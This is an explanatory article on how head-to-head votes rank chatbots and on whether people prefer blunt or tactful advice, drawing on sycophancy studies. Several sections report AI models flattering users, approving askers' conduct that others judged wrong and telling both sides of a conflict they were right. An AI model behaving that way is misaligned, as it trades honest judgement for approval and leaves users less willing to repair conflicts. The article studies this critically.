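# Audience votes on AI answers: why a crowd may prefer harsh advice, and what that says about chatbot quality

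## How a head-to-head vote on AI answers works

In a preference vote, a person chooses one of two answers to the same question, with no marking scheme to follow. Since 2023 such votes have become a standard way to compare chatbots. A website or research team shows people pairs of answers, records which one each person prefers, and uses the results to rank the models. Buyers consult these rankings, and developers train new models on similar human judgements, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. If voters share a habit, such as favouring blunt or gentle answers, it can affect the rankings and, through them, the products.

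People vote on answers because many questions have no answer key. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding cannot look up the correct reply, and neither can anyone grading the chatbot's answer. Scores out of ten are hard to compare, since two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had people compare pairs of answers because they saw no way to hold a large and varied public to one grading standard.

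The website Arena now runs the best-known head-to-head vote on AI answers. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It was later renamed LMArena and became a company before taking its current name. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its ranking of text answers.

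### One vote, step by step

Suppose the woman types her question into Arena's "battle mode". *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (Arena, 2026) describes the steps. The site sends her question to two models and shows her their answers without naming the models. One answer might tell her flatly that she let her sister down and owes her an apology. The other might reach the same conclusion after a paragraph of sympathy. She reads both and votes for one. After she votes, the site reveals which models wrote the answers, and it picks a new pair for her next question.

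The voter doesn't have to pick a winner. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, she can also press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep talking to both models until she prefers one. Among 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad". The decisive votes, meaning those with a winner, were the remaining 64% or so.

Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and Arena does not count votes cast after the names appear towards the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. If one model always appeared on the left, a preference for the left would look like a preference for that model, so a sound test assigns the sides at random. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It reported in a 12 May entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that voters in these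 battles tended to favour the left-hand answer and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it computes the scores.

### Three places to hold a vote

An Arena voter judges answers to her own question, alone and in her own time. She knows what she meant and can tell whether the advice fits her life. But nobody supervises her, and almost nobody else will vote on the same two answers, because she wrote the question and the models would word their answers differently if asked again.

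With a paid panel, a research team picks the questions, collects the answers and pays people to compare them. The team can have several readers judge the same pair to measure how much they agree, and can require them to take their time. But the readers didn't ask the questions and won't have to live with the advice, which may change which answers they prefer.

A show of hands is the least controlled kind of vote. A speaker puts two answers on a screen and asks who prefers which. The audience members are also onlookers, and they can see one another, so once most of the front rows have picked the same answer, later votes are no longer independent. The speaker has often chosen the question too, perhaps because that pair of answers makes a good story. Even if 40 people did vote independently, chance alone could shift the result by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

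### From votes to scores

A ranking needs some way to combine votes on different pairs. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairings. Spread evenly, Arena's 9.2 million votes would come to about 100 for each, and they are far from even, since many old models left the site before the new ones arrived. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

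P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%. The odds on A are e^(a − b), so only the difference between the strengths matters, and an analyst may fix one model at zero and measure the rest from there.

Nobody observes the strengths directly. A computer searches for the set of numbers that would have made the actual votes most probable. For each vote, let h be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and let p be the probability from the formula. The best strengths are those that maximise the sum, over all votes, of

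h × log(p) + (1 − h) × log(1 − p)

Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the result. The method can still rank two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents.

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale from chess. Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players uses the same curve in different units, with a lead of 400 points standing for odds of ten to one. To convert a strength, one multiplies it by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant. For a lead of d points the formula becomes

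P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, Elo's method adjusts two players' ratings after every game. This suits players whose skill changes, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. Bradley-Terry calculates scores from all the votes at once and treats each chatbot's strength as fixed. Arena first used Elo's method, then switched to Bradley-Terry because it gave statistically better estimates. News reports still call the results Elo scores.

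IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published Arena's text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1506. A 21-point lead gives odds of 10^(21/400), or about 1.13 to 1, so Gemini should win about 53% (1.13/2.13) of decisive votes between the two.

The meaning of that 53% depends slightly on how ties are counted. The basic formula doesn't account for ties, and a common fix is to count each one as half a win for both sides. If Arena's calculation does this, 53% is an average score that includes ties. At the 2023–24 rate of ties, the leader would then win closer to 55% of the votes that pick a winner, which is still a small lead.

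Giving each model a single score is also a strong simplification. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the formula implies that A beats C in 69%, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Real votes may not fit this pattern. A model may win on computer code and lose on advice, and its score blends the two according to how often voters asked about each. The 53% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from each model's record against all opponents, not from a count of votes between the two. Arena also adds terms to the formula to correct for length and formatting, which is known as style control. Critics dispute how the site samples its models.

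### Why close ranks are ties

Scores come from a sample of votes, so a different set of voters would have produced slightly different scores. Arena therefore gives each score a confidence interval, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software computes at the 95% level. If Arena collected many new samples of votes and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would produce.

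In the November table, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1506 ± 6 from 18,286. These ranges do not overlap, so Gemini's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the lead is between 9 and 33 points, which means Gemini would be expected to win between 51% and 55% of decisive votes against Claude.

The order of neighbouring models means much less. Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, scored 1520 ± 5, and most of that interval lies inside the leader's. The models in places seven to ten were within two points of one another. Scores also drift. Gemini 4 Neon, a newcomer, was at 1518 on 18 November (Arena, 2026) and at 1513 ± 9 in the table that closed four days later, a drop that can happen without any change in the model.

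Arena deals with this by printing a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Two models tie if their rank spreads overlap. Based on the rounded figures Arena prints, Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third, and Claude Opus 5.5 anywhere from third to tenth or lower. Under this rule the two tie because either could be third, even though their score intervals don't overlap. The rule requires more evidence to separate two models than a direct comparison of their scores does. Headlines about which model came first usually rely on weaker evidence than either test requires.

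### What more votes buy

Intervals shrink slowly as votes accumulate. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes in the same table, roughly twenty times as many as the leader, and its interval of ± 3 was about a third as wide. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before the site lists a model.

The arithmetic is the same for a direct contest. Suppose that 55% of the public really prefers answer A, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, meaning that it would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if the public were evenly split. With p as the true share, the number of votes needed is

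n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.55, about 780 votes are needed. Halving the gap between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples that number, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes | Votes needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (first over second, November 2026) | 51% | about 19,300 |
| 21 (first over fifth) | 53% | about 2,150 |
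| 35 | 55% | about 780 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |

These numbers hold only if the votes are independent, which is rarely true of votes from a crowd. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Repeated votes from one person mostly reflect that person's preferences, so 780 votes from 100 people are weaker evidence of what the public prefers than 780 votes from 780 people.

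A bigger limit is that the vote covers only one question. If 780 people vote on the two answers to the wedding question and 55% choose A, the researcher learns something about those two answers. But the researcher learns little about whether the model that wrote A would also win on a question about a debt, a diagnosis or even another wedding, because all 780 votes are on the same question.

How much this matters depends on how far a model's winning share varies from question to question. Chiang and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge in place of voters. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poems and 53% on film recommendations. Across the eight topics they list, its winning share has a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average)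 of about 15 percentage points. This figure is only an illustration, because it includes some noise from small samples and measures variation between topics rather than single questions.

Take it at face value for a moment. With Q questions, n voters on each, and a standard deviation s between questions, the variance of the estimated winning share is

s²/Q + (p × (1 − p) − s²) / (Q × n)

Adding voters per question shrinks only the second term. For two models that are close overall, 780 votes on one question give a 95% margin of about 30 points either way, while one vote on each of 780 questions gives a margin of about 3.5 points. Arena does well here because nearly every vote is on a new question. A show of hands on one striking example is close to the worst possible test because every vote is on the same question.

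Many votes on one pair of answers can help a researcher test whether voters prefer bluntness. The researcher keeps the question and the conclusion the same, changes only the wording, and sees whether the vote changes. The researcher has to repeat this test on many questions before making a general claim.

### What one vote leaves out

When the woman picks the sympathetic answer, the site records the winner and the loser but not her reason. She may have liked the answer's manner (how it gave the advice) or its verdict (what it concluded), or she may have found it easier to read.

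The vote also doesn't record how strongly each voter prefers an answer. A voter who finds A slightly clearer counts the same as one who thinks following B would wreck a marriage, so 53 mild preferences outvote 47 strong ones.

A win also doesn't show that the winning answer was good. Voters can report that neither answer was good only by choosing "Both are bad", and how often they choose it changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pairs of unchanged models, this option's share of votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 2024 part of their data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Voters grew harder to satisfy but kept preferring the same models, which suggests that comparisons between answers are more stable over time than judgments of whether an answer is good.

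No one checks the facts in an answer unless the voter does. To test how reliable the votes are, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles blind, with access to a search engine. Each comparison took them three to five minutes. Individual students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The students disagreed with each other mostly on questions with no true answer. They disagreed with the voters somewhat more often, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked false statements. The agreement is decent, but the battles compared GPT-4 Turbo with two clearly weaker models. Errors are probably harder to spot when the models are as close in quality as today's leaders.

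Some tests ask voters for their reasons. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such vote on spoken answers, which Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs inside its own chat platform. People talk to a voice model as they normally would. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform also gets an answer from a rival model and asks the user to choose between the two. In the version with spoken replies, users must listen to at least three seconds of each before they vote. The platform gives the user's usual model a new voice so that the user won't recognize it, and it pairs only voices of the same gender. The answer that plays first still has a slight advantage, which the scoring corrects for.

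After voting on spoken replies, the user ticks what was wrong with the losing one: the model misheard, the content fell short, or the speech sounded worse. The user can also add a comment. This feedback doesn't affect the score, but it helps explain it. Qwen 3 Omni's losses were almost all due to the quality of its speech, while 51% of the complaints about GPT Realtime 1.5 concerned misunderstood audio. Early in a conversation, most losses came from mishearing, but from the eleventh turn on, weak content was the main cause. These faults need different fixes, and a developer can't tell from the ranking alone which one to start with.

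The reasons users tick may also be unreliable evidence of why they voted as they did. Users tick them after choosing, so they may be justifying the choice as much as explaining it, and "content fell short" covers both false answers and dull ones. A similar form for personal advice would need separate boxes for what the answer concluded and how it said it, and a voter who disliked both might not know which had decided the vote.

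## What makes advice harsh: the verdict and the manner

People call advice harsh when its verdict is severe, such as "you were wrong" or "leave him", or when its manner is blunt or hostile. The two often occur together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical pair of answers to someone whose partner had taken up vaping and seemed to lie about everything. A human adviser wrote, "End it. You can't fix this for him." OpenAI's GPT-4o began with sympathy, then suggested open communication and professional help. A reader who prefers the human answer may think the asker should leave, or may just be tired of sympathetic openings.

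A blunt answer gives its verdict without softening it, as in "You were wrong." A hostile answer also attacks the asker, as in "You were wrong, and only a selfish person would need to ask." A tactful answer can conclude that the asker was right or wrong.

### Directness, confidence and honesty

Directness is how plainly an answer gives its verdict. "You should leave" is more direct than "some people might consider leaving." Blunt answers are always direct, but a tactful answer can be too, if it expresses sympathy and then gives a plain verdict.

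Plain instructions can put people off even without an insult. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people acted out small decisions with a chatbot that corrected their plans. The direct version told someone planning a burger, fries and a coke that they should not eat these and should eat fruit, vegetables and grains instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered a fresher meal. The direct version caused more reactance, the irritation people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose, and left them less inclined to follow the advice. But participants found the polite version dull. A third version, in which the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, was less persuasive than the polite one but more surprising and funnier. Some of the polite messages also gave a reason or suggested a particular dish,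 so politeness was not always the only difference. The most persuasive wording was not the most engaging, and a vote might reward either quality.

Confidence is how sure an answer sounds. "I may have misread him, but leave" is direct but unsure. An answer is honest if it gives the adviser's real judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that a chatbot would otherwise judge to be bad. The chatbot can be both tactful and honest by acknowledging why the user likes the poem and then pointing out its flaws. If it replies only "I like the poem", the answer is short and plain but dishonest.

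Some gentle answers contain no verdict. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether chatbots give people the help they ask for. In one question, a parent of two who has fought with a partner every day for six months asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. Answers like "both options have merit" and "only you can decide" fail the test. A chatbot can pass without choosing for the parent, but it has to offer ways to decide, such as considering whether the fights follow a pattern the couple could fix and whether there is abuse or contempt. If voters compare a blunt "separate" with a kind answer that avoids the question, the blunt one may win because it is the only one that helps.

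### One letter, four answers

A fair test needs answers that differ in one respect at a time. Take this invented letter:

"My boyfriend and I have lived together for four years. Twice this year he took money from our savings without telling me, and both times he lied when I asked. He says he's ashamed, and I want to believe him. Should I leave?"

Here are four invented answers.

| | Blunt | Tactful |
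|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | "Leave him. He took the money twice and lied twice, and he'll do it again." | "Four years is a lot to give up, and I can see why you want to believe him. You should still leave him. He took the money twice and lied twice, and he'll do it again." |
| **Stay and talk** | "Stay and talk to him. You don't know where the money went, and you can't decide until you do." | "Two lies in a year hurt, and I can see why you're thinking of leaving. You should still stay and talk to him. You don't know where the money went, and you can't decide until you do." |

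None of the four answers is hostile, and the two in each row give the same verdict and reasons with the same confidence. "Leave, blunt" is harsh in both verdict and manner, "leave, tactful" only in verdict, and "talk, blunt" only in manner.

Suppose a researcher puts only "leave, blunt" and "talk, tactful" to a vote, and 60% choose the first. In the Bradley-Terry model, this share corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Let v be the strength that the verdict "leave" adds, and m the strength that bluntness adds. Let i be any extra effect of combining them, which would be positive if bluntness suited "leave" better than "talk". The vote then gives a single equation with three unknowns:

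v + m + i = 0.41

Voters may like bluntness and have no view on the verdict (v = 0, m = 0.41, i = 0), or they may dislike bluntness but like the verdict enough to outweigh it (v = 1.2, m = −0.79, i = 0). The vote is 60% in both cases. Comparing other pairs of the same four answers distinguishes the two explanations.

| Vote | What it measures | First answer's share if voters only like bluntness | First answer's share if voters like "leave" but dislike bluntness |
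|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, blunt v. talk, tactful | v + m + i | 60% | 60% |
| Leave, tactful v. talk, tactful | v | 50% | 77% |
| Talk, blunt v. talk, tactful | m | 60% | 31% |
| Leave, blunt v. leave, tactful | m + i | 60% | 31% |

In the last column, the blunt answer wins its original vote even though 69% of the same voters would prefer a tactful version of it. The last three votes are enough to find v, m and i. The researcher can then use the two pairings not in the table to check whether the formula fits. Each voter should see only one pair, because anyone who reads all four answers can guess the purpose of the test. The tactful answers are also longer, so the researcher would have to adjust for length or pad the blunt ones.

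The combined effect, i, is worth measuring because the effect of manner can depend on content. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots moved towards the user's opinion and two kept a balanced view. Within each pair, one paid compliments and the other stayed neutral. Moving towards the user's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust in it, but made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust. Sun and Wang did not include a hostile chatbot, so their results do not show how people react to insults.

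### Same verdict, different manner

Isley and colleagues tested the effect of a reply's manner while keeping its verdict the same. They took their cases from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The verdict was always that the asker was in the wrong. An AI model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive, meaning that its language showed the asker's view had been considered, whether or not the writer agreed with it.

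The rewriting instructions included a worked example in which the asker had complained that reserved parking spaces sat empty and were a publicity stunt. The original comment said the asker was wrong, since the spaces help people collecting orders, parents with small children and pregnant customers. The rewrite still told the asker "You're in the wrong" and gave the same three reasons, but it also acknowledged that empty spaces can look like a stunt. The instructions also recommended softening claims with words like "sometimes", pointing out any real agreement with the asker, and describing what would be good rather than what was bad.

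To measure receptiveness, the researchers had an AI judge score each reply from 0 to 4 on ten features, such as acknowledging the asker's view or asking hostile questions. They weighted these features using 2,860 texts that people had rated in earlier work. Each point for contempt or insult lowered a reply's receptiveness by 0.351, about four times the 0.084 for each point of open disagreement. The measure is rough, since its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings.

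For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They used 100 posts, half with a human comment and half with an answer from an AI model, and each participant judged five. Participants first said whether they thought the asker was in the wrong. They then read the original reply and its rewrite side by side, in random order and without labels. They rated the quality of each on a seven-point scale, then said which one the asker would be more likely to listen to and which writer they would rather ask about a problem of their own. They answered the last two questions on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite).

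| Average advantage of the rewrite | Human comments, all participants | Human comments, participants who blamed the asker | Model answers, all participants | Model answers, participants who blamed the asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | 1.50 | 1.66 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Asker would listen | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Would ask this writer | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The rewrites scored higher on every measure. Participants agreed that the asker was wrong in 62% of cases and still preferred the more receptive reply in those cases, so sympathy for the asker is unlikely to explain the preference. The weakest result is the quality gain for model answers among people who blamed the asker, which was 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.28). That gain could be zero, though the gains on the other two measures for the same group are clearly positive. Adjusting for length and dropping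 four participants who failed an attention check changed the results little.

Rewriting helped human comments much more than it helped the models' answers, which were already more receptive by 1.4 standard deviations on average and so had less to gain. The instructions also let the rewriter drop sarcasm and "dunks", which were probably more common in the human comments. Much of the 1.50-point gain may therefore come from removing hostility rather than bluntness. A comment like "End it. You can't fix this for him" is blunt but contains no contempt, so a tactful version might improve on it much less.

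Fluency may also account for some of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human comments, so participants were comparing a forum user's prose with a machine's. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may read better for reasons unrelated to receptiveness. This is less of a problem in the model comparisons because the same model wrote both versions. The gain in quality in those comparisons was small.

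The rewrites may also have changed more than the manner. Softening claims makes an answer sound less sure, so the experiment does not fully separate tact from confidence. The severity of the verdict may have changed too. When the researchers checked their rewrites of human comments, they counted a soft "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict as a firm one. They also screened the 100 experimental items by hand, but only to confirm that the asker was judged to be in the wrong in both versions.

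The researchers left out sensitive cases such as abuse. They also removed profanity, which made some originals milder than the comments people had posted. They asked participants what they preferred and what they thought the asker would do, but did not observe whether anyone followed the advice. The participants were also onlookers who had nothing to lose from it.

Even so, this is fairly direct evidence against the idea that readers generally like a harsh manner. If similar readers chose a blunt answer over a gentle one in an ordinary vote, its verdict or reasons would be a likelier explanation than its bluntness.

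### When tact counts as flattery

Tact also complicates tests of sycophancy, the habit of deferring to users or flattering them at the expense of independent judgement. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a widely used set of tests for social sycophancy, which they define as excessively protecting a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The tests measure four behaviours: validation (affirming the user's feelings or outlook), indirectness (offering vague suggestions instead of clear guidance), framing (accepting the user's account of the problem without question) and moral sycophancy (taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is).

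An AI judge decides whether each answer validates the user, whether it is indirect, and whether it accepts the user's framing. A model's score on each measure is its rate minus the human rate. On 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of answers, against 22% for humans. They were indirect in 84%, against 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, against 60%. To test moral sycophancy, the researchers showed each model both sides of the same conflict, one at a time. On average, models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

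The moral test is about the verdict, since a model that clears both sides does not judge consistently who was wrong. Validation and indirectness are mostly about manner. The 2025 version of the paper similarly classed emotional validation and indirect language as matters of expression, and its other three measures as matters of substance. A model could score high for validation because it excuses bad behaviour, or because it is kind while calling the behaviour bad.

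Isley and colleagues scored answers that found the asker in the wrong for sycophancy, combining ELEPHANT's validation, indirectness and framing measures with a measure of how positive the answer was. More receptive answers scored as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers then rewrote human comments to be more receptive and scored them again. According to an AI check, 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, yet their sycophancy scores rose sharply. Almost all of them counted as validating or as more positive than before. A developer who trained a model to lower these scores could end up with one that takes the user's side just as readily but is ruder.

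The test itself creates part of this overlap, because the instructions told the rewriter to restate one of the asker's views and the validation measure detects very similar language. The researchers also report that they mistakenly included some instructions about validation in their framing prompt, which may have increased the overlap. Their criticism does not apply to ELEPHANT's moral test, which they left out of the total. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that the right amount of validation depends on context, since it can comfort one person and mislead another. So the two teams disagree less about the evidence than about whether a high score should count as a fault.

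*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies ELEPHANT's scoring to models at successive stages of training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the same framework and notes that developers often tune consumer chatbots to be warm and supportive, qualities that overlap with what ELEPHANT measures.

Confusing the verdict with the manner also affects how people read preference data. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets of the kind developers use in training. The preferred answers were validating in 38% of cases and indirect in 58%, compared with 33% and 54% for the rejected ones. These differences are small but statistically significant, and they run against the idea that harshness wins votes. But the verdicts in these pairs could differ too, so we can't tell whether tact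 or a more lenient verdict explains the preference.

Changing a model's manner can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once in the asker's own words and once as a story about "Person A". They scored each pair 1 if the model was easier on the asker in the first version, 0 if it was easier in the second, and 0.5 if the verdicts matched. An average of 0.5 means the model did not favour the asker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.47 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.49. Telling the models to be more receptive raised the averages to 0.56 and 0.54, so an instruction about manner also made the verdicts more lenient.

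A two-step method largely avoided this. The model first wrote its normal answer, then rewrote it to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. Claude's average was then 0.48 and Gemini's 0.50, although both models had become much more receptive. A developer who rewards tact without checking the verdict may also get more lenient verdicts.

### When a severe verdict is right

Tila Pronk, a relationship therapist and associate professor of social psychology at Tilburg University, thinks chatbots are too eager to please. In 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics put her on stage at the InScience Film Festival with Olivia, a robot that sends spoken questions to ChatGPT and reads out the replies. Amelink reports that an audience member asked whether it was normal or healthy for a couple to fight a lot (*Should you get relationship advice from your therapist*, 2026). Pronk answered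 that constant fighting makes people ill, but that frequent arguments can be fine if the couple stay respectful and make up well. Olivia gave much the same answer in substance, and Pronk called it "pretty good, very close".

She complained that AI advice in general was "stroking our ego". She said a therapist sometimes has to hold up a mirror and redirect a client, and that people sometimes need to hear "stop". This supports firm verdicts and direct language, but not hostility, since a therapist can say "stop" kindly. It is also one practitioner's opinion, which the event did not test. Amelink's report records no audience vote. A vote would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Pronk answered before the robot and the audience knew which answer was whose. On the last question, Olivia repeated Pronk's answer almost word for word.

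Whether "leave" is the right verdict depends on how likely staying is to end badly, and on how much worse it is to stay wrongly than to leave wrongly. Let p be the probability that staying ends badly, and suppose that staying wrongly does k times as much harm as leaving wrongly. "Leave" is then the better advice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If staying wrongly and leaving wrongly are equally bad, the adviser should recommend leaving only when staying is more likely than not to end badly. If staying wrongly is four times as bad, a 20% chance of a bad ending is enough. A severe verdict can therefore be right even when the adviser thinks staying will probably turn out well, and an honest adviser can admit that doubt and still say "leave". For a couple who argue about chores, leaving may be the worse mistake. If it is four times as bad as staying wrongly, the threshold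 rises to 80%.

Voters have to guess both numbers from one person's account, and they often disagree. Isley and colleagues found that even when the verdicts of the top Reddit comment and an AI model both went against the asker, participants thought the asker was not in the wrong 27% of the time. The experiment left out cases of violence and abuse, where k is likely to be largest. A frightened person might miss a warning softened with sympathy, or might stop reading a blunt one after the first line, and the experiment cannot show which is more likely.

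## Who is voting: the asker, the onlooker and the crowd

The raters in Isley and colleagues' study were reading about strangers' conflicts, and those strangers might have rated the same replies differently. One person hung their litter on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked Reddit whether that was all right. The top-voted commenter, quoted in Fortune (2026), explained that the lack of bins was deliberate: "they expect you to take your trash with you when you go." GPT-4o's reply, as printed in The Decoder, sided with the asker. It began, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and then expressed regret that the park had no bins.

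The person with the litter may well prefer GPT-4o's answer, while someone who walks in that park every morning would probably prefer Reddit's. A Reddit member might upvote Reddit's answer partly because hundreds of others already have. "People prefer the blunt answer" could be true of the walker and the Reddit member but false of the asker, so the claim means little unless it specifies who is voting.

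### Askers like to hear that they were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot takes the asker's side. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the community had ruled against the asker. On average, the models approved of the asker's conduct in 51% of them. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to compare approving answers with critical ones.

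In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the asker in one of four conflicts from the forum. Reddit users had blamed the asker in all four, and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed the asker's actions or agreed with those users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or put things right. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

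The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Effect of approval on | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
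| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people less willing to make up with the other person and gave them a higher opinion of the adviser. Half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who had read criticism.

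Among people discussing their own conflicts, the gap in quality ratings was a modest 0.46 points. Its confidence interval (0.27 to 0.66) implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a random person with the approving chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group roughly 59% of the time. If votes followed the ratings, that would be a lead of about 63 points on Arena's scale, three times the gap between first and fifth place in its November ranking. This is only a rough guide to a vote, because each participant saw one kind of reply and could not compare the two.

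The replies differed mainly in their verdict. The first experiment also varied their style, with half warm, informal and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. The warm style had no detectable effect on how right participants felt, how willing they were to repair the conflict or how good they thought the reply was. Approving replies increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but by less when the style was warm. These results fit the small gains that Isley and colleagues got from making AI answers more receptive. But the experiment had no blunt or hostile style, so it can't show how askers react to an insult.

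In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The human label raised the quality rating of the same replies by 0.64 points. A forum comment that readers know a person wrote may therefore start with an advantage over a chatbot's answer. The label had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed participants' view of the conflict.

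These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the gaps in the table could come from a reward for approval, a penalty for criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group and report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that argues back

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison. The largest of their five studies followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. One group had 12 conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, another with a neutral one and a third with a challenging one. A fourth group only answered surveys.

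All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so that they would differ in how they treated the user's views but not in manner. A second step removed approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Each chat with the challenging chatbot began with a hidden exchange instructing it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

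Users of the challenging chatbot felt less understood than users of the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their own views, which may have been a benefit on topics like these. The neutral chatbot also did worse than the sycophantic one on the first four measures, but its users were no less certain of their views. Users therefore seem to reward approval itself, not just the absence of criticism.

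The three groups did not differ detectably in how many people dropped out, so being challenged did not seem to drive people away. About 84% of those with a chatbot finished all 12 sessions, though a $10 bonus for finishing probably helped. The study also found no difference in emotional well-being between the groups.

The longer-term results mostly compare the sycophantic group with the neutral one. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Their average satisfaction with their real social lives was 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. These effects are small, and they don't show whether three weeks with a chatbot that challenged people improved anyone's relationships.

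In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, each participant had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes, but some of the gap between approval and criticism in the earlier experiments may have come from criticism prompting people to reconsider.

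Another of the five studies comes close to a preference vote by askers. Each of 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each of the three chatbots, which were labeled Models A, B and C in random order. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

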